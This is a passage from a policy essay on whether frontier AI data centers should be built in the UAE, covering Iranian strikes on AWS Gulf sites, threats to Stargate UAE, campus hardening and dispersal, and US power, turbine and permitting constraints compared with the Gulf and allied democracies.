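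If the host government seized the chips, Washington could stop new deliveries the same day, but it couldn't get the installed chips back, and the only sure way to disable them would be to bomb a country that hosts American troops. The cluster's share of world computing power would halve in about six months. The first stage of the campus would need roughly that long to train one frontier model, so a host without stolen weights would finish its first model as its advantage was disappearing. With a full gigawatt, it could train one in about a month, which makes the later stages much more dangerous than the first.

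The United States can still limit that danger by withholding chips from any stage of the campus that hasn't received them. About 200 megawatts are nearly built, and 4,800 remain. BIS stopped reviewing each shipment to G42 in July 2026, but at the April 2027 expiry it can decide again how much more computing power to put within the Emirati government's reach.

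## Attack on data centers by a third country

Aschenbrenner lists three dangers, all of which might come from the host government: theft, seizure and leverage. He left out an attack by one of the host's enemies, the only harm known to have happened to American data centers in the Gulf so far. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

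### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In response, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American forces. AWS soon reported outages in the UAE. According to The Stack, it first said only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure, and took nearly 36 hours to say that they were drones. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it.

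AWS described structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Servers need constant power and cooling and have to stay dry, so a small warhead that cuts a power feed or starts a fire can disable a data center even if the machines inside are intact.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers some distance apart but within 100 kilometers of each other, so that a customer with copies in two zones should stay online if one fails. This works well against fires, floods and power cuts, which rarely affect two places on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit both. The first strikes brought down two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

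In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took the whole AWS region there offline. By then most customers had followed AWS's advice to move their work elsewhere. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes the company as saying that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Work continues on the other two UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

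If an attack destroyed a data center, an AI company could recover its data more easily than it could replace its chips. A model's weights fit on a few drives, so the company can keep copies on another continent. During training, it can save the model every hour or so and resume from the last copy. To replace a large cluster, it would have to wait for new chips from Nvidia, and perhaps longer for the power equipment, since large electrical transformers often take two years or more to arrive.

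### Confirmed damage and Iranian claims

Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs its missile program, have claimed more hits than anyone else has confirmed. In late March they named 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology firms and G42. On 2 April they said they had struck Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).

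The claim about Oracle seems to be mostly false. The Star's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026) reports that Dubai's media office denied it. But w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* adds that the office later acknowledged a "minor incident" when debris from an intercepted weapon fell on the front of the Oracle building in the Dubai Internet City business district. Nobody was hurt. The first denial was therefore incomplete, which is a reason to treat Emirati statements with some caution too.

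The April claim about Amazon has better support. Bahrain's interior ministry reported an attack on a company's facility without naming the company, and AWS later said it had lost its second zone that month. The Guards said they had destroyed the site, but nobody else has confirmed this.

Fighting picked up again in July. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reports that President Trump suspended the ceasefire on 8 July, and that the Guards later claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahraini infrastructure with cruise missiles in response to American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) says nobody could verify this at the time. The Guards made a similar claim three days later, which Newsit's *Φρουροί της Επανάστασης* (2026) reports without comment from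 Amazon or Bahrain. *Cloud není připraven na válku*, from the Czech portal Centrum.cz, says European satellite images confirm the damage but doesn't identify the images. Even if the July claims are true, the missiles hit a cloud region that had been out of service since April.

All the confirmed damage was to ordinary cloud data centers. No one has yet attacked a frontier AI cluster.

### Threats against Stargate UAE

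In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map and pictures of the construction site. The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi (The Straits Times). The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war.

Being near the base may help protect the data center, because air defenses around one could cover the other. But missiles that miss the base could land on the campus, and so could debris from successful interceptions, as happened at the Oracle building. A builder choosing a site purely for safety would avoid building next to something Iran already wants to hit.

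In October, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, again threatened attacks on "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if intense fighting resumed (Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026)). Later that month, the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened to punish anyone in the region who gives money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies, and announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to do so (EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026)).

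Rezaei went further in a CNN interview at the end of November, reproduced in WSVN's *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*. He said that if Trump restarted the war, Iran would hit American companies' unfinished data centers in the region and set off a crisis worse than the one in 1929. That is hard to believe. Stephen replies in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Gulf defenses intercept most Iranian attacks and that the American AI industry doesn't depend on the region. The chips known to be licensed for the UAE by late 2025 made up roughly 0.7 percent of the world's AI computing power. Losing them might frighten investors, but it wouldn't stop any American company from building AI.

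The threat would matter more if the campus were finished and a frontier developer did much of its computing there. A president deciding whether to strike Iran would then have to consider that the developer could lose its main cluster. Aschenbrenner worried that such a site would give its host leverage, but it would also give leverage to a hostile neighbor with enough missiles. This may worry the Emirati rulers less than it should worry Washington. If Powers is right that they invest in American AI partly to secure American protection, a valuable American cluster within Iran's reach gives the United States another reason to defend them.

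### The redesign of the campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first strikes. In May Ambassador Al Otaiba promised to "harden what needs hardening", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Reuters gave the first details on 11 September, citing six unnamed people, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the ten-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country.

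Officials are also considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, and additional backup power and cooling. Three sources told Reuters that the new design includes interceptors for drones and missiles as well as electronic jamming. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to approval or how it would affect costs and timing. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) retells the Reuters story, but its headline is slightly misleading. The $30 billion refers to Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt, which Reuters' sources expected to go ahead at its current site with some added protection. Only the later four gigawatts would move.

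G42 said work was going as planned, which doesn't contradict this, because the first gigawatt can proceed on schedule while planners revise the plans for the rest. G42 and Humain have promised to harden their sites but have given no specifics.

The cheapest protections are nets and jamming. Nets can catch a slow drone but not a ballistic missile, and jamming does little against a drone that follows a preset route without outside signals. Interceptors work better. By 10 May Emirati air defenses had shot down more than 2,800 Iranian missiles and drones, but enough got through to put most of AWS's UAE region out of action.

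Putting the data halls underground would protect the chips well, but it can't hide the whole site. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so a one-gigawatt hall inside a mountain would need surface equipment to remove about a gigawatt of heat. The power lines and substations would be outside too. An attacker could stop the chips by hitting this equipment, although the owner could repair it sooner than replace the chips.

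Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed Gulf data centers before the war, told EnterpriseAM that hardening them is possible but expensive, and makes the economics of building there more doubtful. Air defense alone probably wouldn't make the data centers uneconomic, since a Patriot battery with its missiles costs around $1 billion, about 2 percent of the price of a one-gigawatt AI data center. The supply of interceptors may be a bigger constraint, because in a long war the UAE would also need them for its cities, airports and desalination plants.

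### The cost of splitting a training cluster

Spreading chips across several sites makes little difference to inference, but it complicates training because the chips share corrections after every batch. The usual way to split a training run is to put a complete copy of the model at each site, give each site part of the batch, and send the corrections between them.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B gives an idea of the traffic between sites. Each batch took about six seconds on 16,000 chips. If Meta had split the work between two sites, each would have had to send the other about 0.8 terabytes of corrections per batch. Sending that in six seconds requires a connection of about 1.1 terabits a second. The first stage of Stargate UAE would have 11 to 15 times the computing power of Meta's cluster, so it would finish the same batch in about half a second and need perhaps 12 to 17 terabits a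 second. A single pair of modern optical fibers can carry roughly that much, and a cable holds many pairs.

Distance within the UAE adds only a few milliseconds of delay, so it is not much of an obstacle either. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it had linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to train models together. Engineers can also let each site work alone for hundreds of batches before it shares its corrections. Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that this could cut traffic between sites about 500-fold with little loss of quality, though it tested the method on very small models.

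The main drawback of splitting the campus would therefore be the expense of duplicate equipment and staff, not slower training. Every site needs its own substation, cooling, spare parts and air defense, and its own secure rooms if it holds valuable weights. Iran would also have more cables to cut, and Rezaei put cables first on his list. If the cables between sites were cut, each site could still serve users or train smaller models, but the sites could not train a large model together.

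Dispersal also trades a small chance of disaster for a larger chance of interruption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site has a 10 percent chance of taking a serious hit in a year. A company with a single campus has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. With five separate sites, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000, but the chance of losing at least one is 41 percent. A company that lost one site could resume its training run on the other four, so this is usually a good trade. However, the calculation assumes that the hits are independent, and the hits in March were not.

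### Why builders have carried on

Most construction in the Gulf has continued. EnterpriseAM reports no broad stoppages on more than $100 billion of major AI projects, although insurance costs have risen sharply. Khazna, G42's data-center builder, still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. In September Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of technology investment in the Gulf by 2030. The war has caused some delays, partly because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and a worldwide equipment shortage has caused others.

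This is weaker evidence of confidence than it looks, because a company that has already paid for half a building will usually finish it. New commitments are more informative, and only $2 billion of Microsoft's total was new. Tahir Gok, a data-center consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further. OpenAI's unsigned lease is consistent with that caution, though the company hasn't given a reason for not signing.

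Building in a war zone can still make commercial sense. If a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion, runs for five years and has a 2 percent chance of being destroyed each year, the expected loss is about $5 billion, or somewhat less because the chips lose value as they age. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures for American sites, delaying a gigawatt of capacity by a year costs about the same. So a company that would otherwise wait a year for power in the United States might reasonably accept a 2 percent annual risk in Abu Dhabi, but not a 10 percent one. Nobody can estimate the actual risk with confidence, and it depends mostly on whether the war resumes.

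That calculation leaves out the burden on others, who pay for the missiles that defend the company's data center and have to deal with the advantage Iran gains by threatening it.

### Distance from an enemy and form of government

The strikes are a good reason not to put the most important clusters in the Gulf, but that reason doesn't depend on the Gulf states being autocracies. Abu Dhabi is about 250 kilometers from the Iranian coast, whatever its form of government. Israel, where AWS has its third Middle Eastern region, is a democracy and has also been under Iranian fire. Seoul is about 50 kilometers from North Korea, and both China and North Korea have missiles that can reach Japan.

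The risk of missile attack complicates Aschenbrenner's exception for close democratic allies. He wanted Japan and South Korea in his coalition, but a cluster in either would be more exposed to attack than one in Texas. If vulnerability to missiles is a reason to avoid a site, it is a stronger argument for building in the United States, or in an ally far from any enemy, than for building in democracies generally.

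An attack would also be less damaging than the harms he had in mind. A thief gets the model and a government that seizes a data center gets the chips, but an attacker gets neither. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If it lost a quarter of that to missiles, it would still have more than five times as much as China. The loss would matter most in the last months of a close race, when a rival would have the strongest reason to attack.

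The war has also brought the United States and the UAE closer together. BIS cited the UAE's part in the war when it loosened the chip rules in July 2026. The risk of Emirati disloyalty might therefore seem smaller than it did in 2025, although the risk of a missile attack on the campus should seem greater.

### Sabotage in the United States

Supporters of Gulf sites can reply that American data centers are vulnerable too, because they are just as large and as easy to find on satellite images, and most have no air defense. In 2013 gunmen shot up an electrical substation near San Jose, California, disabled 17 transformers, and were never caught. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to destroy bombers thousands of kilometers from the front. A hostile state could try a similar attack in Texas, or attack the software that runs a site's cooling.

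Distance from an attacker still protects a data center a great deal. Attackers who smuggle weapons into a country need agents, trucks and luck, and they lose the advantage of surprise after the first attack, whereas Iran could fire at the UAE for weeks from its own territory. The UAE has more practice at air defense than almost any other country, but that is because it has had to defend itself against attacks.

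*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats attacks on data centers as a normal part of competition over AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. It would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, perhaps by spoiling a training run with a cyberattack. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or bomb the data center. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could discourage any country from racing for superintelligence.

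The theory depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time and believing that sabotage would work, and neither is certain. But if the theory is even partly right, an AGI cluster will be a target anywhere, so building it in Texas instead of Abu Dhabi won't remove the risk of attack.

Attacking a data center in Texas would be riskier than attacking one in the UAE. A missile fired at Texas would almost certainly start a war with the United States. China might judge that it could damage an American company's cluster in the UAE, especially by covert means, without provoking the same response. But it would also have to consider that a stray missile could kill American troops at Al Dhafra. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise countries to build large data centers in remote places, so that a strike need not kill many people or set off a wider war. The UAE site is close to the opposite, since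 it is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi and next to an air base.

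## Whether the United States can build the capacity at home

A company that puts a cluster in Abu Dhabi accepts some risk of theft, seizure, pressure and Iranian missiles. It might accept those risks if it couldn't get enough electricity elsewhere, but Aschenbrenner's last premise is that it can get enough in the United States. People who doubt him may mean that the United States can't build enough data centers, builds them too slowly, or builds them too expensively, and only some of these objections would justify building abroad.

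### The gas calculation

Aschenbrenner starts with the Marcellus and Utica shales, the gas-bearing rock around Pennsylvania, which he says produce about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. He calculates that this gas could generate 150 gigawatts of electricity with simple generators, or 250 gigawatts with combined-cycle plants, which also use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. This part of his calculation is right. A cubic foot of gas holds about 0.3 kilowatt-hours of heat, so the daily output supplies roughly 450 gigawatts of heat. Simple generators convert about a third of that to electricity, and combined-cycle plants convert about 55 percent.

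He estimates that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new wells. But at his rounded figure of 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well, 1,200 wells would supply only 50 gigawatts with simple generators or 83 with combined-cycle plants. The table shows what 100 gigawatts would take under his assumptions.

| For a 100-gigawatt cluster | Simple generators | Combined-cycle plants |
|---|---|---|
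| Gas needed (billion cubic feet a day) | 24 | 14.4 |
| New wells | 2,400 | 1,440 |
| Drilling time with 40 extra rigs, at three wells a month each | 20 months | 12 months |
| Wells needed each month to replace used-up gas | 36 | 22 |

The last row differs most from the essay. Aschenbrenner writes that each well yields about 20 billion cubic feet over its life and that two new wells a month would keep production steady. By his own figures, it would take 22 to 36 new wells a month, which would require seven to twelve rigs instead of one. Shale wells also lose much of their flow in the first year, so drillers would need more wells than the table shows.

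Aschenbrenner's estimate is still the right order of magnitude. About 80 rigs were drilling in the Marcellus in 2019, roughly twice as many as when he wrote, so the industry has worked at the necessary pace before. The United States has enough gas for any cluster that a company has seriously proposed. Generators have been harder to get than gas, as he expected.

### Turbines and transformers

GE Vernova, one of the main makers of large gas turbines, signed agreements for 52 gigawatts of turbines in the first nine months of 2026 and expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). That is more than six years of production at the rate of about 20 gigawatts a year that the company had planned to reach by then. Dubach also puts the wait for the largest turbines at six years. Aschenbrenner's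 estimate of about two years for a combined-cycle plant is reasonable only for a buyer who already has a turbine.

He also assumed that gas plants would cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt will be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. But even at $2,500 per kilowatt, a complete plant for a one-gigawatt data center would cost $2.5 billion, about a twentieth of the roughly $50 billion cost of the data center itself. The six-year wait for turbines is therefore a bigger obstacle for AI companies than the price.

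Transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site, are also scarce. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026), from New York University's research institute DRI, says that buyers now wait four or five years for them, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. It also says that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. A company can't avoid these queues by moving to Abu Dhabi, because the manufacturers sell worldwide, though G42 may have ordered earlier than some American developers.

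Many builders have responded by generating power on site with whatever equipment they can get. Elon Musk's xAI ran its first Memphis data center partly on trailer-mounted gas turbines. Microsoft and Chevron are planning a five-gigawatt gas project in West Texas, and Meta has ordered ten gas plants for a site in Louisiana. Dubach counts these projects as evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI companies would turn to gas despite their climate pledges. That seems fair, though neither the Texas nor the Louisiana project is near the Marcellus shale.

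Announced power plants do not always get built, however. *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), from the energy research firm BloombergNEF, counts 124 gigawatts of announced on-site gas plants for data centers, but the firm could find a target opening date for only 56 percent of that capacity. It estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data centers in a year. If that pace doesn't improve, developers will need 48 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2035 to meet the firm's forecast.

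### What America is building

Despite the shortages, the United States is building data centers far faster than any other country. Goldman Sachs expects American data centers to use 41 gigawatts in 2026 and 66 in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. BloombergNEF forecasts 118 gigawatts of installed capacity by 2030. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that the seven American sites of OpenAI's Stargate venture alone will exceed nine gigawatts by 2029, nearly twice the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus.

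The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. BloombergNEF puts development time at 5.3 years for the biggest cloud companies and 8.4 for everyone else, but this includes 3 and 5.7 years, respectively, spent arranging land, permits and power before construction starts. American developers build quickly once they have permits and power.

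These forecasts are uncertain. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 figure by 52 percent in about seven months. Companies that have never built a data center are behind 52 of the 100 largest American projects, some of which will be late or won't be built.

The same firm provides the best figure for supporters of Gulf sites. It estimates that the chip industry's expected sales would justify adding 207 gigawatts of data centers in the United States between 2023 and 2033, but that energy constraints will leave companies 63 gigawatts short. It lists putting more chips abroad as one way to close the gap. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he already had chips he couldn't plug in. But in a December 2025 newsletter listed in *AI energy use*, Epoch AI's researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

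Even if BloombergNEF is right, the Abu Dhabi campus could close only about 8 percent of a 63-gigawatt gap. The shortage is therefore a rather weak argument for building the campus, though it is a good one for building more power plants.

Aschenbrenner's timetable now looks too fast. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks for 2028 would have less than a quarter of the ten gigawatts he projected for that year, and his 100-gigawatt cluster would take up about 85 percent of the American data-center capacity forecast for 2030. The United States probably can't build that cluster by 2030, but neither can the UAE, whose total electricity use averages only about 20 gigawatts.

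### Connection queues and federal rules

Before connecting a large data center, a grid operator has to study whether the grid's lines and power plants can serve it. Large users have asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand it has ever recorded. But developers often ask for power in several places and build in one. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

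In 2026, ERCOT began sorting the serious projects from the rest. In September it provisionally admitted 362 large users requesting 191.8 gigawatts to its first group study and excluded 373 others requesting more than 300 gigawatts, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). The admitted users alone requested about twice as much power as all of Texas uses at its peak.

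Zanon contrasts the UAE with an American grid-connection queue of about 2,300 gigawatts. That queue consists mostly of proposed power plants and batteries, and developers have historically built less than a fifth of what they applied to connect. Its size is therefore a poor measure of how much America could build, although long queues do delay serious projects while engineers study speculative ones.

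The federal government has tried to speed up data center construction and grid connections. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to simplify environmental reviews for large data centers and to offer federal land for them, two of the changes Aschenbrenner had asked for. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees most interstate power transmission, told six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for large power users. FERC wants them to handle connection requests within 90 days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. Data centers may have to pay for grid upgrades and either provide their own power or use less when supplies are tight.

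Data centers could connect to the grid much sooner if they were willing to draw less power from it when demand peaks. A grid operator may need new lines and plants before it can guarantee a data center full power on the hottest day of the year. If the data center can run on its own generators during those hours, it can often connect to the existing grid. FERC has ordered PJM, the largest American grid operator, to offer services of this kind to customers located beside power plants, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

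But federal regulators' authority is limited. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large users that hadn't brought new generation to match their demand, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). FERC has little say over ERCOT, whose grid lies entirely within Texas, and none over local zoning.

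### Resistance in Texas and Virginia

Aschenbrenner wrote that "America can build like none other (at least in red states)." Texas was the obvious example, with cheap gas, open land and a pro-business Republican government. On 3 August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for large data centers until ERCOT had audited them. He extended the pause to state environmental permits on 21 September, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

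Texans of both parties were objecting to data centers because of the strain on the grid, pollution from gas generators, and water use in a dry state. Many towns also gain few permanent jobs. Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs at OpenAI's site in Abilene, but the Texas Tribune reported that running it takes about 100 people, and rents in the city are up nearly 50 percent (Kern).

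Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who takes office in January. She had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, but state regulators resumed environmental permitting later in November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT plans to finish its audit by 10 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by early December only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they might publish their answers about energy and water use.

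Texas is still building data centers. Environmental permits were frozen for only about eight weeks, and work continued at sites that already had power. Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings in Abilene by September. The freeze mainly delays projects that would open around 2028 or later, and a moratorium under Hinojosa could delay them further. There is resistance outside Texas too. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* notes that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, voted in September to pause new applications.

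Aschenbrenner expected climate policy to be the main political obstacle and did not say how to deal with voters who don't want a data center nearby. He wanted the federal government to override utility regulation on national-security grounds. That might work legally, but it would anger those voters and weaken the checks on government that, in his view, make America a safer place for AGI than Abu Dhabi.

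### The UAE's electricity supply

The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Zanon. One gigawatt of data centers running all year would add 8.8 terawatt-hours, and the full five-gigawatt campus would add 44, or a quarter of the country's 2025 use. That share could reach 35 percent if the campus's official capacity leaves out cooling. In the United States, five gigawatts would add about 1 percent to electricity use.

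The UAE has a head start because of its Barakah nuclear plant. In Khaleej Times' *How Barakah nuclear plant gave UAE a head start* (2026), G42's Talal Al Kaissi says the government began planning the plant, without AI in mind, after a 2007 study predicted that electricity demand would reach 40 gigawatts by 2020, about twice what existing plants could supply. The four reactors now produce about 40 terawatt-hours a year, slightly less than the full campus would use. Al Kaissi says that starting a nuclear program when the campus was proposed would have meant waiting more than ten years for the power.

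The Barakah nuclear plant's output already goes to homes, desalination plants and aluminum smelters, though it has probably let older gas plants run less, leaving some of their capacity to spare. Abu Dhabi is also building 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, designed to deliver one gigawatt day and night from 2027. New gas plants at Al Dhafra will be able to run when solar output is low. Together these could plausibly power the first gigawatt of the campus.

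The other four gigawatts would require far more construction. The UAE's energy minister expects the country to add more than 22 gigawatts of clean capacity by 2031, according to The National's *AI growth to drive 500% surge in data centre power demand* (2026). If most of this is solar, which produces about a quarter of its maximum output on average, it would supply an average of five or six gigawatts, barely more than the campus needs, leaving little for growth elsewhere. The UAE could burn more gas, but it already imports some from Qatar, and it would have to compete with other buyers for turbines.

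Builders in Abu Dhabi probably still get permits faster than in the United States, and they don't have to worry about voters.

### Capacity, speed and cost

The evidence doesn't show that the United States is unable to build enough data centers at home. If it were, it would have a strong reason to build abroad. But the country has the gas, land and money, and its data centers already use far more power than the whole UAE. BloombergNEF's 63-gigawatt gap is a forecast of what companies will fail to finish by 2033, so it is evidence that the United States builds too slowly, not that it can't build.

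Building in the United States costs slightly more than building in the Gulf. Between 2026 and 2030, a data center without its chips should cost an average of $11 million per megawatt in the UAE and $13 million in North America, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026), which cites 451 Research. Building in the UAE would therefore save $2 billion on a one-gigawatt site, or about 4 percent of the total cost with chips. Cheaper electricity would save more, but running a one-gigawatt site at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour costs only about $600 million a year, so even half-price power would save just $300 million a year. These savings are a poor reason to accept a national-security risk.

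Delay is the only complaint about building in the United States that could justify going abroad. A year's delay costs the owner of a one-gigawatt data center $5 billion or more, by the Carnegie Endowment's figures, which is far more than the owner could save on construction and power by building elsewhere.

So far, though, the Gulf hasn't been faster at building large sites. G42 and its partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 and expect the first 200 megawatts at the end of 2026. Khaleej Times reports that S&P, a credit rating agency, expects the full gigawatt within about three years. Construction in Abilene began in mid-2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the site had 824 megawatts running by November 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to the UAE, which had to wait for chip licenses and then went through a war, but a company choosing a site has to allow for both.

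The speed of building in the Gulf could also matter more to a single company than to the country. OpenAI can't use Meta's spare power, so a site in Abu Dhabi could be its quickest option even when the United States as a whole has plenty. For the country, going without the campus's full five gigawatts would delay growth in total capacity by about four months, since BloombergNEF expects American capacity to grow by about 15 gigawatts a year between 2030 and 2035.

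Four months could matter on Aschenbrenner's view, so supporters of the campus could cite his urgency as a reason to build it. But most of the campus is unlikely to open before 2030, and his argument doesn't require America to have room for every data center. Companies could prioritize frontier training at American sites and send ordinary chatbot traffic abroad, though nobody has required them to.

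### Allied democracies

Carnegie found that allied countries had little computing capacity in 2025, but some have enough electricity for much more. France exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, mostly because of its nuclear plants. That is twice what the full Abu Dhabi campus would use. Companies couldn't rely on the whole surplus, since France needs more power on cold days and became a net importer in 2022, when many reactors were out of service, but there is enough for several gigawatts of data centers.

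Price is no obstacle to building in Europe. Khaleej Times puts the average cost there at $12 million per megawatt, between the averages for the UAE and North America. The Emirati investor MGX is backing a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral and France's state investment bank. Gulf money can therefore help build AI data centers outside the jurisdiction of Gulf governments.

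Canada may be the most secure candidate. It has gas and hydroelectric power, is close to American companies, and is far from any likely attacker. But its grids also have limits. In 2025 Alberta's grid operator capped new connections for large users at 1.2 gigawatts until 2028. Japan and South Korea import most of their fuel and are within range of hostile missiles, so they are better suited to manufacturing chips, the role Aschenbrenner preferred for them.

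Allies are a better alternative to the Gulf than they were in 2024, but not a quick one. Voters in Alberta or near Paris can object to a data center for the same reasons as Texans, and few allied builders have experience with gigawatt sites. Still, the backers of the French campus plan to open its first part in 2028, about a year before S&P expects the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. If they keep to that schedule, a company that chose France over the UAE would lose little time.

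## The case that refusing the Gulf would strengthen China

The United States could probably manage without a giant campus in Abu Dhabi, but supporters of the agreements also argue that a refusal would push the Gulf states towards China. If so, Aschenbrenner made the wrong comparison, because Abu Dhabi would still get its data centers and fill them with Chinese chips.

Supporters of Gulf data centers argue that the Gulf states will build AI capacity whatever Washington does, and that if they can't buy American chips, they will buy Chinese ones. Their orders and investments would then help China's chip industry grow. Supporters also argue that a country that runs its data centers on American technology is easier for Washington to influence than one that depends on Huawei.

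David Sacks, who negotiated the deals alongside fellow White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, made this case most often. In July 2025, he said that the United States already had a hostile country on one side of the Persian Gulf and asked, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" (The National (2025)). In Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, he said that China "would love to make these deals". A White House spokesperson told The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* that the agreement would help ensure that the world's AI runs on American chips and models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick mainly answered the security objection, promising strong guarantees against diversion.

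Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that export controls cost American companies revenue they could have reinvested in jobs and innovation at home, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. He was talking about sales to China, but the same reasoning applies to the Gulf. Microsoft's Brad Smith told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the race with China would depend mostly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He cited Huawei's success in 5G phone networks as proof that the first supplier is hard to displace.

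The Biden administration accepted part of this reasoning. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* points out that it supported Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42 while tightening chip controls. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration wanted to refuse all sales to the UAE, so the practical choice was how much to sell and on what conditions.

### Whether the Gulf would build anyway

The Gulf states kept up their AI plans in 2025 while American officials considered their license applications, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the region. In September the UAE released K2 Think, an openly available reasoning model that researchers praised. But K2 Think has only 32 billion weights, and its developers started from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so a country can do this work with a modest cluster. The developers ran the finished model on chips from Cerebras, an American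 company.

Five gigawatts of data centers need a much larger supplier. In May 2026, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress said in Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* that Washington had approved only a fraction of the chips promised to G42, and that none had arrived. G42 had kept building anyway. The UAE can build data halls and power lines without Washington's approval, but for a year after the agreement it could not fill the halls with chips.

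### How many chips Huawei could sell

The second step requires a Chinese supplier with chips to spare. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who oversees BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year (Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). He expected most of them to stay in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), but warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly.

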